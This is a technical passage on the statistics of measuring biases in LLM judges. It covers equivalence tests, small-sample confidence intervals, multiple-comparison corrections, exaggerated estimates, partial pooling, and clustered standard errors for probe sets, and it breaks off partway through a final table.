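Equivalence testing assumes that a bias is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest bias that would be harmless, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a bias above the margin and one to rule out a bias below the negative of the margin. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the evaluator can call the bias negligible. Checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between these two limits gives the same result. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows 5% at its own end.

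Suppose 200 probes yield 22 verdicts for the first slot, 18 for the second and 160 that are not directional. The signed bias is +0.02, with a 90% interval from about −0.03 to +0.07. This is good evidence that the bias is smaller than 0.10, but not that it is smaller than 0.05.

If the true bias is exactly zero, 80% power takes roughly:

n = 8.56 × d ÷ margin²

If a judge's true bias is zero and 20% of probes are directional, showing that the bias lies within a margin of 0.10 takes about 172 probes, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 686. Detecting a bias as large as the margin takes a similar number. But few judges have a bias of exactly zero, and the number of probes needed rises steeply as the true bias approaches the margin. For a judge whose true bias is 0.05, showing that it lies within 0.10 takes about 489 probes.

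The margin should be based on the comparison the judge will make. If one model's answers always come first and there are no ties, a signed position bias of 0.05 raises that model's win rate by about 2.5 points. That may not matter when two models are 20 points apart, but it does when they are three points apart. The evaluator also has to choose the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise, they may be tempted to pick one that the interval happens to fit.

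### Comparing two judges

To compare two judges, the evaluator should run both on the same probes where possible. The evaluator can then use McNemar's test on the probes where one judge flips and the other does not. The formula above still works, with d as the share of such probes and s as the difference between the flip rates.

If two judges with flip rates of 20% and 10% are tested on the same probes and flip independently, both flip on 2% of probes and exactly one flips on 26%. Detecting the ten-point difference then takes about 202 probes. If the judges tend to flip on the same hard probes, so that both flip on 8%, exactly one flips on only 14% and about 108 probes are enough. Using different probes for each judge loses the benefit of this overlap and takes about 200 probes per judge.

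Comparing two separate intervals by eye can't replace this test, because the intervals are computed without using the pairing and can overlap even when the difference is significant.

### Intervals that hold at small samples

The ± formula is called the normal approximation. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent measurements follow a normal curve, so it can be unreliable when there are few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well several kinds of intervals work when the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results from each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They then measured each kind of interval's coverage, which is the share of intervals that contained the true rate.

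With 100 items, intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they did worse. The bootstrap, which many evaluators use to avoid assuming a normal curve, was no better. It draws thousands of new samples with replacement from the observed results and takes the middle 95% of their averages.

Both methods calculate their intervals as if the observed flip rate were the judge's true rate. If the true rate is 2%, about 36% of 50-probe sets contain no flips. For those sets, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, and every bootstrap sample also contains no flips, however many we draw. Both intervals then contain only 0% and miss the true rate, so neither method can cover a rate of 2% more than 64% of the time.

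The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error is calculated from that possible rate instead of the measured one. With zero flips in 50 probes, it runs from 0% to 7.1%. The upper limit is a little higher than the 5.8% above because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end. With two flips, the Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 13.5%, while the normal approximation runs from −1.4% to 9.4% and so includes negative flip rates, which are impossible.

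Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For zero flips in 50, the two have nearly the same upper limit. They also tested the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage, but found it wider than necessary. They warn in their title against using the normal approximation with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but deliberately don't name an exact size at which it becomes safe. That size depends on the true rate, and the Wilson interval takes no extra work anyway.

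Arawjo ran a larger comparison to choose the default methods for evalstats, an open-source Python package for analysing AI evaluations. The table below gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals on simulated yes-or-no data. The last two rows are for differences between paired results, the kind of data that McNemar's test uses.

| Interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
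| Single rate, normal approximation | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Single rate, bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| Single rate, Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Paired difference, bootstrap | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 88.6% |
| Paired difference, Bonett-Price | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 96.7% |

Seven of the twelve true rates in these simulations were at most 10% or at least 90%, which makes the test harder than Bowyer and colleagues'. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, the bootstrap interval for a single rate contained the true value 85.5% of the time with 15 items and 95.3% with 100. So with 100 items and a moderate flip rate, any of these methods will probably be reasonably accurate. But a good judge rarely flips, so its flip rate is in the range where the normal approximation and the bootstrap are least accurate.

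The Bonett-Price interval is a small correction to the normal approximation for paired data. It adds one imaginary verdict in each direction, which raises the total number of probes by two, then applies the usual formula to the adjusted shares. Suppose that on 50 length probes, the judge prefers the longer version four times, never prefers the shorter one and calls a tie on the rest. The normal approximation puts the signed bias between about +0.005 and +0.155, and the bootstrap interval also excludes zero. But if both directions were equally likely, four verdicts would all go the same way one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of bias. The Bonett-Price interval runs from −0.01 to +0.17, which correctly includes zero.

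Bowyer and colleagues (2025) recommend a Bayesian method for paired data, but Arawjo disagrees. In Arawjo's simulations, the method's coverage fell to 89.0% in the worst case, while coverage of the Bonett-Price interval never fell below 91.7%. The Bayesian method detected more of the real differences, though (24% against 20%). Each worst-case figure comes from only 300 simulated datasets, so the difference in coverage between the two methods is somewhat uncertain. Both are much better than the bootstrap, whose coverage on paired data fell as low as 1% in one scenario.

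As a stress test for comparing models, Arawjo included cases where nearly all the disagreement went in one direction. Such cases are fairly ordinary for biased judges, as Claude-v1's results in the 2023 order-swap test showed.

The evalstats package does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo says this cutoff is only loosely based on the simulations, in which it was especially hard to control false alarms at that size without losing power. The cutoff is not a recommendation to use 15 probes. Three flips out of 15 give a Wilson interval from 7% to 45%, which is valid but too wide to be much use for most decisions.

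### Is five enough?

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) appear to show in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* that much smaller sets can be enough. They compared the scores that five open-weight models gave student essays with those from human graders. They measured bias as the average gap between the two, so the items are human-labelled essays rather than constructed probes. For each combination of model, prompt, scoring criterion and portion of the data, they looked for the smallest sample that revealed a bias.

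| Essay collection | Combinations | Median sample | 90th percentile | Largest sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | 120 | 5 | 5 | 85 |
| DREsS | 60 | 5 | 176 | 650 |
| ASAP 2.0 | 20 | 10 | 175.5 | 1,460 |

On two of the three collections, then, a median of five essays was enough. (In two of the DREsS combinations, even the full collection did not reveal a bias.)

These numbers depend on the stopping rule. Kucia and colleagues started with five essays, computed a 95% bootstrap interval for the average gap, and stopped if the interval excluded zero. Otherwise they added five more essays and computed it again. Five was the smallest sample they tried, so the median could not have been lower.

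With only five essays, the bootstrap finds a bias far too often when there is none. If the model scores all five essays below the human graders, every bootstrap sample has a negative average error, so the interval must exclude zero. For an unbiased model whose errors are equally likely to go either way, all five errors go in the same direction one time in 16. Errors in both directions can also produce an interval that excludes zero. If the errors follow a normal curve, the total false-alarm rate at five essays is about 15%, instead of the intended 5%.

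Repeating the test makes this worse, because each new interval is another chance to exclude zero by luck. Even with an accurate 95% interval at every look, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five looks at the accumulating data and 25% after twenty (100 essays here). If the evaluator kept adding essays indefinitely, an unbiased model would eventually fail. The essay study's rule already has about a 15% chance of a false alarm on the first look, so its total is higher still.

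Its result for ELLIPSE is nevertheless believable, because the biases there are huge. Llama-3.1-70B, prompted with only the names of the criteria, scored grammar 1.04 points too low on average on a scale from 1 to 5. The published figures for agreement and spread imply that the gaps for individual essays had a standard deviation of about 0.63 around that average. The number of essays for 80% power is roughly:

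n = 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ bias)²

This gives about three essays, but the evaluator also has to estimate the standard deviation from those same essays, which raises the number to five or six. So a handful can be enough to show that this model marks grammar too harshly.

For a small bias, the stopping rule is a poor guide to how many essays are needed. With the full scoring guidelines, the same model scored ASAP 2.0 essays only about 0.05 points too low, and the standard deviation of the gaps was about 0.86. For these values, the formula gives a sample size of roughly 2,300 essays, but the rule stopped at 515 in one portion of the data and 1,460 in the other. Because the rule stops as soon as an interval excludes zero, it tends to stop when chance has made the bias look larger than it is. The resulting sample size is partly luck, and another evaluator who planned for 515 essays would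 be more likely to miss the bias than find it.

Kucia and colleagues suggest using small human-labelled sets to estimate such offsets and correct the scores. Five essays can be enough to detect an offset but are too few to correct for it reliably. At a standard deviation of 0.63, a proper 95% interval from five essays is about ±0.8 points, so the correction for grammar could range from very slight to nearly double the true offset.

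The simplest remedy is to fix the number of items in advance. An evaluator who wants to save money by stopping early can instead check the results a few planned times, using wider intervals. With four checks, for instance, a 98.75% interval at each keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%, provided the intervals have their nominal coverage.

### The power of a 250-item benchmark

Few benchmarks report which effects they had too few items to detect. One exception is *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), which tests whether judges change their verdicts when someone rewords the instructions. The study ran 25 judges on four tasks with 130 to 250 items each. Each judge received every item twice with one wording and twice with another, and the repeats gave a baseline for how often the judge agrees with itself. The effect is the judge's agreement across wordings minus this baseline,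 so a negative value means that rewording makes the verdicts less stable.

For each combination of judge and task, Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated a minimum detectable effect, using the same two numbers as the power formula above:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time in 11 combinations, which were set aside. In 36 of the remaining 87, the measured effect was smaller than the minimum detectable effect.

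| Task | Usable combinations | Average effect | Below their own minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 | 0 |
| Judging whether a statement is true | 24 | −0.057 | 10 |
| Choosing the better response | 20 | −0.045 | 13 |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | 24 | −0.034 | 13 |

The 250 items for the coherence task were more than enough. On the two tasks where the judge chose between texts, more than half of the combinations had too few items, even though one of those tasks, relevance, also had 250.

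Bellibatlu and colleagues call these 36 results "uninformative rather than null". They are right to warn against reading the results as evidence of stability, but "uninformative" is a little too strong. An estimate is significant at 1.96 standard errors, while the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 standard errors. An estimate between the two is significant, although a repeat of the study could easily miss the effect. They count 68 of the 87 results as significant after adjusting for the number of tests. All 51 results above their minimum would pass that test, so about 17 of the 36 must have passed too. Those 17 are evidence of an effect, but their sizes are probably exaggerated.

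It is more useful to compare the minimum detectable effect with the smallest effect that matters. Bellibatlu and colleagues set the latter at 0.02, though only after seeing the first judge's results. For Claude Haiku on the factual task, the interval runs from −0.072 to −0.020, which implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.037. Detecting an effect of 0.02 would take around 860 items instead of 250.

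Pooling the judges increases statistical power without adding items. Averaged over all the usable judges, rewording had a significant harmful effect on every task. But models from one developer tend to share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues treated judges from the same developer as related, which made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. After this correction, the average effect was still clearly above 0.02 on the coherence and factual tasks, but not on the other two. They do not claim that the effect on those two tasks is negligible, since that would take an equivalence test. A pooled average describes judges in general, so an evaluator who wants to use one particular judge still needs enough items to test that judge alone.

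## Why a profile of many biases misleads when the set is small

People usually compare the rows of a profile by looking for the largest bias or for the statistically significant ones. Either way, they tend to select the rows that chance has distorted most. A test set that gives a usable estimate of one bias can therefore still give a misleading profile of many.

Suppose a judge's true flip rate is 10% for each of 12 bias types, and an evaluator tests it on 30 probes per type. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 5.5 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest of the 12 rates averages about 17 points under the binomial distribution. A typical profile would run from about 2% to 20%. The evaluator would probably conclude that the judge is nearly immune to one bias and has a serious problem with another, but the differences come entirely from sampling error, and another 360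 probes would produce a different ranking.

With 200 probes per type, the expected gap is still about 7 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 380 probes per type, or nearly 4,600 in total.

Unequal set sizes also distort a profile, because biases tested on fewer items are more likely to rank at the top or bottom by chance. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, a robustness rate of 80% has a standard error of 3.3 points on the smallest sets (150 items) and 1.8 points on the largest (500). The paper's main table gives the rates without confidence intervals. On fake citations, which have 150 items, Claude-3.5 scored 86.5% and GPT-4-Turbo 84.6%, a difference of about three items.

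Larger sets can show real differences between bias types. Zhou and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Bias Sensitivity Rate was 1.7% for concreteness (a preference for specific details such as numbers) and 22.1% for formatting. With about 315 usable probes per type, sampling error alone would produce a gap of only 5 or 6 points. But five of the twelve types scored between 9.6% and 12.7%, and even these sets are too small to rank those five.

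### False alarms in twelve tests

If a judge has no biases, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding one. For 12 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

In practice, the chance of at least one false alarm may be lower, because tests that reuse the same questions for several bias types are not independent. Even for 12 independent tests, the chance is only about 21% if each has the 1.9% false-alarm rate that Arawjo found for the mid-p test.

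The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 12 bias types, a result is significant only if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no bias, is below 0.0042. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. But a result must be 2.87 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, so keeping 80% power takes about 75% more probes. For the judge from the previous section with a signed bias of 0.10 and 20% directional probes, that means 272 probes per type instead of 155.

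Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer biases than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 12, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 11, and so on, flagging biases until a p-value fails. The looser Benjamini–Hochberg correction keeps the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged biases, at or below 5%. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05 ÷ 12, finds the largest p-value that passes, and flags that bias and every bias with a smaller p-value.

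| Place | P-value (invented data) | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 0.0046 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.0110 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | 0.0190 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |

If the other six p-values are all above 0.10, an evaluator who doesn't correct for multiple tests flags six biases. The Bonferroni correction reduces that to two, Holm to three, and Benjamini–Hochberg to five.

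Holm's advantage over Bonferroni is often small. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compares corrections in audits that look for bias against combinations of personal attributes, using datasets with planted effects. Holm flagged almost the same combinations as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of its flags were correct. It is therefore better suited to a first screening, where the evaluator will retest every flagged bias on fresh probes. Holm is safer if a flag leads straight to rejecting a judge.

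The evaluator also has to decide which tests to correct together. Testing five judges for 12 bias types each takes 60 tests, and correcting only within each judge still leaves many chances for a false alarm. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in model responses to different users, corrects its tests of individual words within each comparison, but not jointly across its nine domains, its models and its metrics. It therefore reasonably treats patterns across domains as descriptive.

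Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, object to this approach. In their view, an effect is almost never exactly zero, so there is little use in guarding against false claims that it differs from zero. This applies fairly well to judges, since it would be surprising if markdown had no effect at all on a judge's verdicts. Gelman and his colleagues worry more that a researcher will get the direction or size of an effect wrong, and none of these corrections changes the estimates.

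### Exaggerated and wrong-sign estimates

Gelman and Carlin (2014) name these two errors in *Beyond Power Calculations*. A type S error is a significant result with the wrong sign, and a type M error is one with the wrong magnitude. They measure type M error by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

Their main example is a survey in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, against 48% for other parents. This difference of eight percentage points was statistically significant, but other research on sex ratios suggests that the true difference is well below one point. Even if the true difference were one point, a significant result from a survey of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average.

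The same calculation works for a judge that always picks one of two answers:

| True signed bias | Probes | Power | Wrong sign, among significant results | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.20 | 20 | 13% | 1% | 2.8 |
| +0.20 | 200 | 79% | almost never | 1.1 |
| +0.05 | 20 | 5% | 25% | 11 |
| +0.05 | 200 | 9% | 3% | 3.5 |

On 20 probes, a result is significant only if at least 15 verdicts favor the same side, which means a score of at least 0.50 in either direction. If a judge's true bias is 0.20, any significant result therefore makes it look at least two and a half times as biased as it is. If the true bias is +0.05, significant results are rare, and one in four of them would lead the evaluator to correct in the wrong direction.

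These ratios depend almost entirely on power, so they are similar in other fields. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) gives an exaggeration ratio of about 2.9 for medical trials at 13% power. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) shows that significant estimates are still exaggerated by a factor of 1.58 on average at 40% power. Wrong signs are a problem only at very low power. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) finds that about 20% of significant results have the wrong sign at 6% power, and a negligible share above about 30%. A bias profile from 30 probes per type may well contain several rows with less than 30% power.

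To calculate a type S or type M error, the evaluator has to assume a value for the true effect. The estimate from the same small sample is unsuitable because it may be exaggerated. Gelman and Carlin recommend taking the value from outside evidence. For a judge, that could be results for similar models on larger test sets, though these go out of date quickly.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, recommends methods that need less guesswork. One is to test whether the effect exceeds a minimum size that matters, instead of testing against zero. Another is to report the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would have been significant. For 20 probes without ties, this is 0.50. An evaluator who knows that the judge's bias is unlikely to be that large can see that a significant estimate probably overstates it. The critical effect size is easy to print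 beside each row, so there is little reason to leave it out.

Choosing the largest of several estimates is enough to exaggerate a bias, even without a significance test. For the judge with a flip rate of 10% on all 12 types, the highest of the 12 measured rates averages nearly 20%. If the evaluator retests that bias type on fresh probes, the expected result is 10%. A team that changed the judge's prompt between the two tests could easily mistake the drop for an improvement.

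### Partial pooling

Partial pooling corrects the estimates themselves. If one bias type scores far above the rest on a small sample, some of the excess is probably luck, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average of the group:

pooled estimate = w × measured rate + (1 − w) × average of all types

w = true variance between types ÷ (true variance between types + sampling variance)

A model that does this is called hierarchical, because it treats each type's true rate as a draw from a shared distribution. The evaluator can estimate the true variance between types by taking the variance of the measured rates and subtracting the part expected from sampling error. In the example where all 12 types have the same true flip rate, the remainder is about zero, so w is about zero and every estimate moves to roughly 10%, the true rate.

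Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of exam coaching in eight schools. The highest raw estimate was a gain of 28 points, with a standard error of 15, and the hierarchical model reduced it to 11. They then simulated 1,000 similar trials with small true differences between schools. Ordinary comparisons between pairs of schools were significant 7% of the time, but only 63% of the significant ones had the right sign. Comparisons from the hierarchical model were significant only 0.5% of the time, but 89% of the significant ones had the right sign.

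Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on JudgeBiasBench give a realistic example of how much rates vary across bias types. After subtracting sampling error, the 12 rates have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points around an average of 10%. With only 30 probes per type, the sampling error would be about 5.4 points and w, the weight on the measured rate, would be 0.54. Pooling would then lower a measured rate of 23% to 17%. If the true rates roughly follow a normal curve, pooling with 30 probes per type makes the profile about as accurate on average as using 56 probes per type without pooling.

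Pooling does worse when one bias is unlike the others. Suppose 11 types have a true flip rate of 10%, the twelfth has 40%, and the measured rates match the true ones exactly. With 30 probes per type, the standard error of the highest rate is about 9 points, so its weight w is 0.48 and the pooled estimate is only 26%. An evaluator who rejects judges with any flip rate above 30% would accept this judge. More probes reduce the error, and with 200 per type the pooled estimate is 36%.

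The pooled profile has a smaller average error in cases like the first, but it can hide the bias the evaluator most needs to know about. A distribution with heavier tails allows for occasional extreme values, so it pulls an outlier less strongly toward the average. It also helps to publish the raw estimate beside the pooled one and to retest any type with an unusually high raw rate.

Pooling signed scores towards their average gives results that depend on an arbitrary choice of direction. Suppose a judge has a bias of +0.20 towards the first answer and +0.20 towards the longer one. The average is +0.20, so pooling changes nothing. If the evaluator instead codes position bias as a preference for the second answer, the same judge's position score becomes −0.20, the average becomes zero, and pooling pulls both scores towards zero. Pooling signed scores towards zero from the start avoids this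 inconsistency.

Bias types may also differ too much to share an average. Zhou and colleagues sort their bias types into four categories, and pooling the seven stylistic types makes more sense than pooling length with race. But two of the other categories contain two types each and the last contains only position, so these categories have too few types to estimate how much the types within each one vary.

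### UK AISI's Skewed Score framework

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from UK AISI, uses partial pooling in a broader framework for evaluating models and their judges together. The framework uses generalised linear models, a form of regression that can handle both scores from 1 to 10 and choices between two answers. Each grade depends on a sum of effects, such as which model wrote the answer, who graded it and how long it is. The analysis is Bayesian, so it combines the data with an initial assumption about each effect (its prior) to give a range of plausible values for that effect.

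Because all the effects are in one model, each estimate adjusts for the others. If long answers tend to contain more markdown, testing for each bias separately on ordinary answers could count the same preference twice. A joint model can distinguish the effect of length from that of markdown if enough answers have one feature without the other.

The paper by Dubois and colleagues follows a fictional researcher, Florence, who has graded 100 answers and wants to know whether she can trust a judge to take over. The first model compares her scores with the judge's, and a later one adds terms for each combination of judge and answering model, to detect judges that favour answers from their own model family. When there are several human and automated graders, the framework uses partial pooling, with each grader's leniency drawn from a distribution for humans or one for automated graders. The estimate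 for a grader with few scores therefore also uses information from the others in its group. This pooling is over graders, so an evaluator who wants to pool over bias types would have to add that level to the model.

In another example, the graders' agreement is worse than chance. Simulating the scores again from the model without each grader's average leniency raises agreement substantially, so most of the disagreement came from differences in the graders' strictness, which an ordinary agreement figure would not have shown.

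All of these results come from simulated data, so they show how to use the method when the data suit it, but not how large real judges' biases are or how well the model fits real verdicts. The ICML 2026 version of the paper, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also relies on simulated examples. In the simulation, the hierarchical model predicted the scores about as well as a simpler model without pooling, because the data had no hierarchical structure. Dubois and colleagues use the hierarchical model anyway to demonstrate it, but advise choosing the simpler one in practice when the two perform similarly.

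The length example shows how pooling could hide a bias. Florence and the judge each compare pairs of answers, and the model estimates how strongly each responds to a difference in length. It draws both effects from the same distribution, which pulls the judge's effect towards Florence's when there is little data. But the gap between the two effects is the best evidence of bias here, since longer answers may be better and Florence may prefer them for that reason. The paper infers from the judge's positive effect that the judge favours length regardless of quality, but that effect alone can't show this.

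The framework also includes a version of equivalence testing, in which the evaluator treats an effect as negligible if its whole interval lies within a region of practical equivalence. The paper mentions a common default region of −0.18 to +0.18 on the log-odds scale. In a pairwise comparison, an effect of 0.18 would raise an even preference to about 54.5%, which is a signed bias of 0.09. That could decide a close contest between two models, so this default will sometimes be too wide.

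### Dividing 1,200 probes

With 1,200 probes and 12 bias types, the simplest plan is to give each type 100 probes. This makes sense when the evaluator knows nothing about the judge and cares equally about every bias.

A pilot run that estimates each bias type's flip rate can improve how the evaluator divides the probes among types. Flip rates near 50% have the largest sampling error, so those types need more probes. To minimize the average squared error, the evaluator should divide the probes in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is each type's flip rate.

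The third plan also accounts for how much harm a wrong estimate would do. Suppose the judge will mark job applications that reveal the writer's gender, and a one-point error in the gender estimate would do as much harm as a five-point error in any other. The gender set then gets five times the share that its sampling error alone would give it.

| Bias types (invented data) | Flip rate | Equal | By variance | By variance and cost |
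|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 40% | 100 each | 171 each | 143 each |
| Four others | 15% | 100 each | 125 each | 104 each |
| Five others | 3% | 100 each | 60 each | 50 each |
| Gender | 3% | 100 | 60 | 249 |

In this example, allocating items by variance reduces the average squared error by only about 16%, and it raises the standard error of the gender estimate from 1.7 to 2.2 points. The plan that accounts for how serious a mistake would be lowers that standard error to 1.1 points. The seriousness of a mistake can differ between bias types far more than their sampling errors do, so it usually deserves more thought than the pilot.

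A pilot of 20 probes per type uses 240 of the 1,200 probes, and its results can be badly misleading. At a true flip rate of 3%, there is a 54% chance that none of the 20 probes flips. The estimated variance is then zero, so the formula assigns that type no more probes. Adding one imaginary flip and one imaginary non-flip to each type's pilot results prevents this, as does setting a minimum of, say, 50 probes per type. Even then, including the pilot in the final estimate makes the rates slightly too low on average, because types that happened to have few flips in the pilot get fewer new probes to correct the error.

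Some methods repeat this adjustment throughout the run. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) updates its estimates as results arrive and uses them to choose the next prompt. In four case studies, it needed fewer samples than dividing them equally would have. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reruns items but stops rerunning those with consistent results, and it stops testing a group of items once the group's interval is narrow enough. Stopping at a chosen width is safer than stopping when an interval excludes zero, because an interval can exclude zero by chance partway through the run.

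The evaluator can often save more probes by testing fewer bias types. If every comparison will run in both orders and the judge will never see who wrote an answer, the probes for position and author labels may be unnecessary. With 12 types, 100 probes each and a Bonferroni correction, the smallest detectable signed bias is about 0.16 when 20% of probes are directional. Dividing the same 1,200 probes among six types lowers it to about 0.11, partly because the correction is less strict with fewer tests.

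### Two judges on the same probes

Choosing between judges adds another source of error if each judge is tested on different probes. One set may contain closer pairs, and the judge that gets the harder set will look more biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks and found that a judge's rank could shift by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another. Published profiles from different test sets are therefore a poor basis for choosing a judge.

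Giving similar judges the same probes can greatly reduce the number needed to compare them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the answers changed 14.7% of verdicts for MiniMax-M2.7 and as few as 11.7% for another MiniMax release. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 2,000 probes per judge if each judge had a separate set. If both judges took the same probes and both changed their verdicts on 10% of them, about 560 would be enough.

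*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of statistical power in language research, finds that a statistically significant difference between two models is more likely to have the wrong sign when the test set is small, the true difference is small, or the models agree less often. Two versions of one judge will probably flip on many of the same probes, so comparing judges from different developers may require a larger set.

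Comparing whole profiles takes even more data. Suppose an evaluator claims that formatting bias exceeds length bias by more in judge A than in judge B. This claim depends on four flip rates. With 100 probes per bias type and flip rates near 10%, each rate has a standard error of 3 points, and the comparison has a standard error of about 6 points if the errors are independent. Reducing that to 3 points would take four times as many probes. Giving both judges the same probes lowers that number if they flip on the same ones, but the evaluator would still have to correct for multiple comparisons, because any pair of bias types could have produced such a claim.

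## Errors that more probes do not remove

The sample sizes in the last two sections assume that the probes are independent of each other and that the evaluator uses the judge under the same conditions as in the test. If either assumption is false, extra probes can make the interval much narrower without bringing the estimate much closer to the truth.

### Ten variants of each question

An evaluator who needs 200 probes may write 20 seed items and have a model produce ten variants of each. Variants of one seed tend to get similar verdicts. Suppose the overall flip rate is 20% and the correlation between variants of the same seed is 0.5. If one variant flips, each of the other nine has a 60% chance of flipping.

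Let each probe have a variance of σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of the m variants of one seed. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances. The m variants have m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so their total has a variance of mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). For independent probes it would be only mσ². Survey statisticians call the extra factor the design effect:

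design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of probes ÷ design effect

Ten variants with a correlation of 0.5 have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 probes give about as much information as 36 independent ones.

| Seeds | Variants of each | Probes | Design effect | Worth in independent probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 5.5 | 36 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 25.5 | 39 |
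| 100 | 2 | 200 | 1.5 | 133 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 |

With 20 seeds at this correlation, adding variants can never give more precision than 40 independent probes would. Variants can still reduce the number of seeds to write. In the earlier flip-rate example, 136 seeds with ten variants each could replace the 246 independent probes, which saves 110 seeds but requires more than 1,000 extra probes.

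When the number of variants differs between seeds, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using the average for m. This approximation is reasonable unless a few seeds have far more variants than the rest. Probes can also be related without sharing a seed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that benchmark prompts often come from a modest number of templates and prompts from one template tend to get similar responses.

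When prompts are rarely reused, the correction makes almost no difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applied it to human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users write their own prompts, and the standard errors barely changed.

### Clustered standard errors

The evaluator does not need to know the correlation in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for clustered standard errors, which takes it from the data. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each probe's score and adds up the differences within each seed. Then:

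clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared seed totals) ÷ number of probes

Suppose no variants flip for 12 of the 20 seeds, two of the ten variants flip for four seeds, and eight flip for the other four. That makes 40 flips in 200 probes, or 20%. The average is two flips per seed, so the seeds' deviations from the average are −2, 0 and +6. The squared deviations sum to 12 × 4 + 4 × 0 + 4 × 36 = 192, and the clustered standard error is √192 ÷ 200, or 6.9 points. The ordinary formula gives 2.8 points. The 95% interval is therefore about ±14 points instead of ±5.5.

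Even ±14 points is slightly too narrow, because there are only 20 seeds. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of at least 50 clusters (here, seeds) and warns that with 11 to 20, tests at the 5% level give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. When all seeds have the same number of variants, a simple remedy is to treat the 20 seed averages as the data and use the t distribution, which allows for small samples. This gives about ±15 points. The same method works for signed scores.

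Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on several benchmarks. MGSM has the same structure as the example, with 250 school maths questions, each asked in ten languages. Its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question, so the 2,500 items gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the ratio was 3.05. These figures are for the accuracy of answers, and the correlation between bias probes could be higher or lower.

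### Repeated runs

Running the judge again on the same probe adds even less than a new variant. Each probe has its own long-run probability of flipping. Repeated runs measure that probability more accurately, but they add no information about other probes. With N probes and R runs of each:

variance of the estimate = (variance between probes + variance within a probe ÷ R) ÷ N

The variance between probes is a measure of how much their flip probabilities differ. The variance within a probe comes from the judge's randomness, and reruns reduce only this part.

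Suppose the flip rate is 20%, with a variance of 0.12 between probes and 0.04 within them, and the evaluator can afford 400 runs. (One run of a position probe includes both orders.)

| Probes | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.0 points |
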